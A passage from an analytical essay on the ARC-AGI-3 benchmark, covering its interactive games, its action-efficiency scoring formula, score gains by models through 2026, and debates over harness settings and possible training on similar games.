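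ARC scores rose at about the same time as these other abilities, but something else may have raised both. A new model usually has more training data, more computing power and longer chains of reasoning than the one before it, and its developer may have trained it for programming, mathematics and ARC in the same year. The scores would then be correlated across models even if learning to solve ARC puzzles did not make a model better at programming.

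Specialised solvers help show why the correlation is little evidence of cause. Suppose four general models score 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% on ARC, and 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on a mathematics test. The correlation is a perfect 1. If we add VARC, which scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1 after practice on the training tasks, and Cognizant's group of eight small transformers, which scored about 80%, the correlation falls to about 0.16, because both can only produce grids and so score zero on the mathematics test. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck point out that VARC's success doesn't establish what kind of reasoning individual ARC tasks require, but these two systems can evidently do a good deal of it without being able to do any other kind of task.

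One could reasonably leave such networks out, because nobody uses an ARC score to predict whether a grid-solving network can do algebra. The correlation might still be useful for comparing general models. But a general model trained heavily on ARC is also partly specialised, so its ARC score would overstate its other abilities. Companies don't disclose how much they train their models on ARC, so outsiders can't tell which scores to discount.

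General models can also do badly on ARC while doing well elsewhere. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the company's surprise at GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the new version. OpenAI says the model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and beat the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.

### The games in ARC-AGI-3

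ARC-AGI-3 replaces puzzles with 135 turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no demonstration pairs or instructions, and so has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

If the blob-counting puzzle were such a game, the player might see some blobs and an empty strip. It might try the keys and find that one colours a cell of the strip, and the level might end when the strip had one coloured cell for each blob. Later levels could add a complication, such as blobs that merge when they touch. In the real games, too, the player has to use what it learned on one level in the next.

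ARC Prize made 25 of the games public and split the rest equally between a semi-private and a private set. It made the hidden games harder than the public ones and based them largely on different ideas, because it worried that practice on public puzzles had inflated scores on the earlier versions.

The foundation also checked that the games differed from one another. It considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than their two separate solutions combined. This test is lenient. If each separate solution is 1,000 lines long, the games fail only if a program of 1,000 lines or fewer solves both, so the second game would require almost nothing new. Two games could share a third of their solutions and still pass.

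### How the games are scored

On the earlier versions, a score is the share of tasks that a system solves. On ARC-AGI-3, it also depends on how many actions the system takes, compared with people who played the game for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* defines the score for level *l* as

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

where *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is the human baseline. Ten people tried each game. To find the baseline for a level, ARC Prize ranks those who completed it by number of actions and takes a performer near the middle, such as the third of five. People who failed the level don't count, so an average person would probably score below 100%.

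The score for a game with *n* levels, of which the system completes the first *k*, is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k}l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k}l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}l}\right)$$

Later levels therefore count for more, and being faster than people on some levels can't make up for failing others. The final score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each, and a model completes the first three in 20 actions each. It gets (10/20)², or 25%, for each of those levels. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25/15, or 10%, although it completed 60% of the levels. If it completed all five at the same pace, it would score 25%. On ARC-AGI-2, a model that solves every puzzle scores 100% however long it takes.

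Percentages on ARC-AGI-3 therefore can't be compared with those on the earlier versions. A drop from 69% on an earlier version to 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't mean that a model has lost over 99% of its ability. Even within ARC-AGI-3, a model could raise its score from 5% to 20% just by completing the same levels in half as many actions.

### From under 1% to over 60%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading commercial model, 0.50%. It had scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

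The strict scoring doesn't explain such a low result. ARC Prize stops a model that uses five times the human number of actions on a level, so any completed level earns at least about (1/5)², or 4%. Opus 4.6 averaged 0.50%, so it completed at most about an eighth of the levels, when later levels are given more weight. Its skill with static puzzles carried over poorly to a format in which it had to find the evidence itself.

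Scores rose quickly over the following months. The table gives results on ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries over only the notes a model saves from one move to the next, and on setups that also preserve the model's reasoning.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | With reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Unknown |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, OpenAI's own test |
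| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Unknown |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Unknown |

The Opus 5 result comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December figures come from Faisal's news report and warrant more caution.

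ARC Prize also changed the prompt in its standard test when it tested Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. In the new prompt, it more explicitly invites models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize didn't retest the six earlier models because of the cost, so the March scores might have been somewhat higher with the new prompt.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on ARC-AGI-2 (90.4% and 92.5%), but Opus 5 scored about four times as high on the standard ARC-AGI-3 test. A high score on static puzzles was evidently a poor guide to how well a model would do in ARC-AGI-3's games. A specialised system also did better than the language models of March. In a 2025 preview contest, Tufa Labs scored 12.58% on three hidden games with a small image network trained to predict which actions would change the screen. The network presumably could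 do little else, though the preview used different games, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

### How much came from the harness?

ARC Prize excludes harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 from its official results because they may contain people's knowledge of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* supports this policy with an experiment. Outside researchers built harnesses with access to three public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but on another game, BP35, it stayed at 0%.

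The foundation concludes that the benefits of such a harness don't carry over from games its designers have seen to games they haven't. But TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had access to. Unless they knew it some other way, the harness worked extremely well on one unfamiliar game and failed on another, which is evidence of patchy transfer. The 97.1% score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the screen and choose sensible moves with the right support.

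The Duke harness could work on a new game partly because it lets the model write Python code to search and reorganise the record of its earlier moves, which would be useful in almost any long game. A harness with a strategy for a particular game would be much less likely to help in others.

OpenAI also attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to memory, since the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the model with two general settings, one that kept the reasoning and another that summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports 38.3% with these settings, against 7.8% in the official test. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI describes a tripling, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

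Chollet replied that settings available to every customer are fair if the developer hasn't designed them for ARC-AGI-3, but acknowledged that different settings for different companies make comparison harder. ARC Prize now reports results both from the standard test and with the model's reasoning preserved. GPT-6 Astra's standard score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored over 98% at both levels. Perhaps the model used some of the extra effort in the standard test to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

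The headline of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far. Preserving Astra's reasoning added 37 points, but similar settings took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%. Even allowing for differences between the tests, most of the gap between that score and Astra's 99.9% probably comes from the newer model.

### Mistaking a new game for an old one

Replays of the games show some of what went wrong for earlier models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding assistants compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

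The models often explained an unfamiliar game by comparing it to a familiar one, such as *Tetris*, *Frogger* or *Pong*. In a game about combining keys, GPT-5.5 mistook the game for *Breakout* and scored zero. Earlier learning transferred to the new task here, but it made the model perform worse. Because one part of the screen looked like *Breakout*, the model assumed that all of that game's rules applied and used its actions to test them.

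More often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and two moves later it detected that another key dipped the container in paint. It never combined the two actions to reproduce the target picture.

A model could also pass a level while misunderstanding the game. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions even though it had wrongly inferred that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into matching places, and the false inference misled it. This is the interactive equivalent of solving a grid puzzle with an unintended rule. The mistake became visible because the second level depended on the same mechanism, whereas an ordinary ARC task ends after its test inputs.

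ARC Prize attributes the failures to a weak grasp of how the games work, but poor memory may have contributed. OpenAI later used the paint game to demonstrate its settings. It reports that no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with its reasoning preserved. The models were different, so this doesn't explain Opus 4.7's mistakes, but a model that loses its reasoning between moves could easily fail to connect two things it has noticed. ARC Prize's analysis also doesn't count how often each kind of failure occurred.

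### Did Opus 5 reason better or practise more?

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning, which it thinks let the model explore and plan more independently. As evidence, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections, behaviour the testers hadn't seen before. It also completed five public games that no model had completed before, four of them at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

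Anthropic may instead have trained Opus 5 on similar games. Development of the model continued after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement. The company could have collected examples of good exploration and recovery from mistakes, or rewarded the model for winning new games in the same style, without using any of the test games.

Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private benchmark that also consists of interactive puzzle games, gives some support to this explanation. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on a particular genre of game.

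Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall, and Opus 5 had still improved across Witness as a whole. Ning later agreed that the gains extended beyond one genre but maintained that they were far smaller on his benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring makes the two gains hard to compare. Halving the number of actions quadruples a level's score, so a moderate improvement in efficiency can raise the score greatly. In principle, Opus 4.8 could have scored 1.5% while completing over a third of the levels by weight, all very slowly, and Opus 5 could have scored 30.2% while completing slightly fewer at human speed. The newly completed public games make that unlikely, but the twentyfold rise still exaggerates the change in what the model could do. Unless Witness uses a similar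 formula, the same improvement in play would raise the Witness score by less.

There is a little evidence of improvement outside this style of game. The blogger derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5 was the first model to finish a dungeon he had invented. The forum version of the post, *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, describes ten rooms, three keys and a room the player must rotate with a crank. Anthropic is unlikely to have trained on this game. However, the blogger had adjusted his harness the night before, and Fable 5 had already worked out the rotating room in two of three trials.

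Opus 5 probably became better at reasoning about unfamiliar games, since it also improved on Witness, but its ARC-AGI-3 score is a poor measure of how much. More tests with unfamiliar formats would give a better estimate. One example is Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, which has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game that Epoch doesn't name. A developer can't easily prepare a model for a game without knowing which one it is, although the model may still know the original game well.
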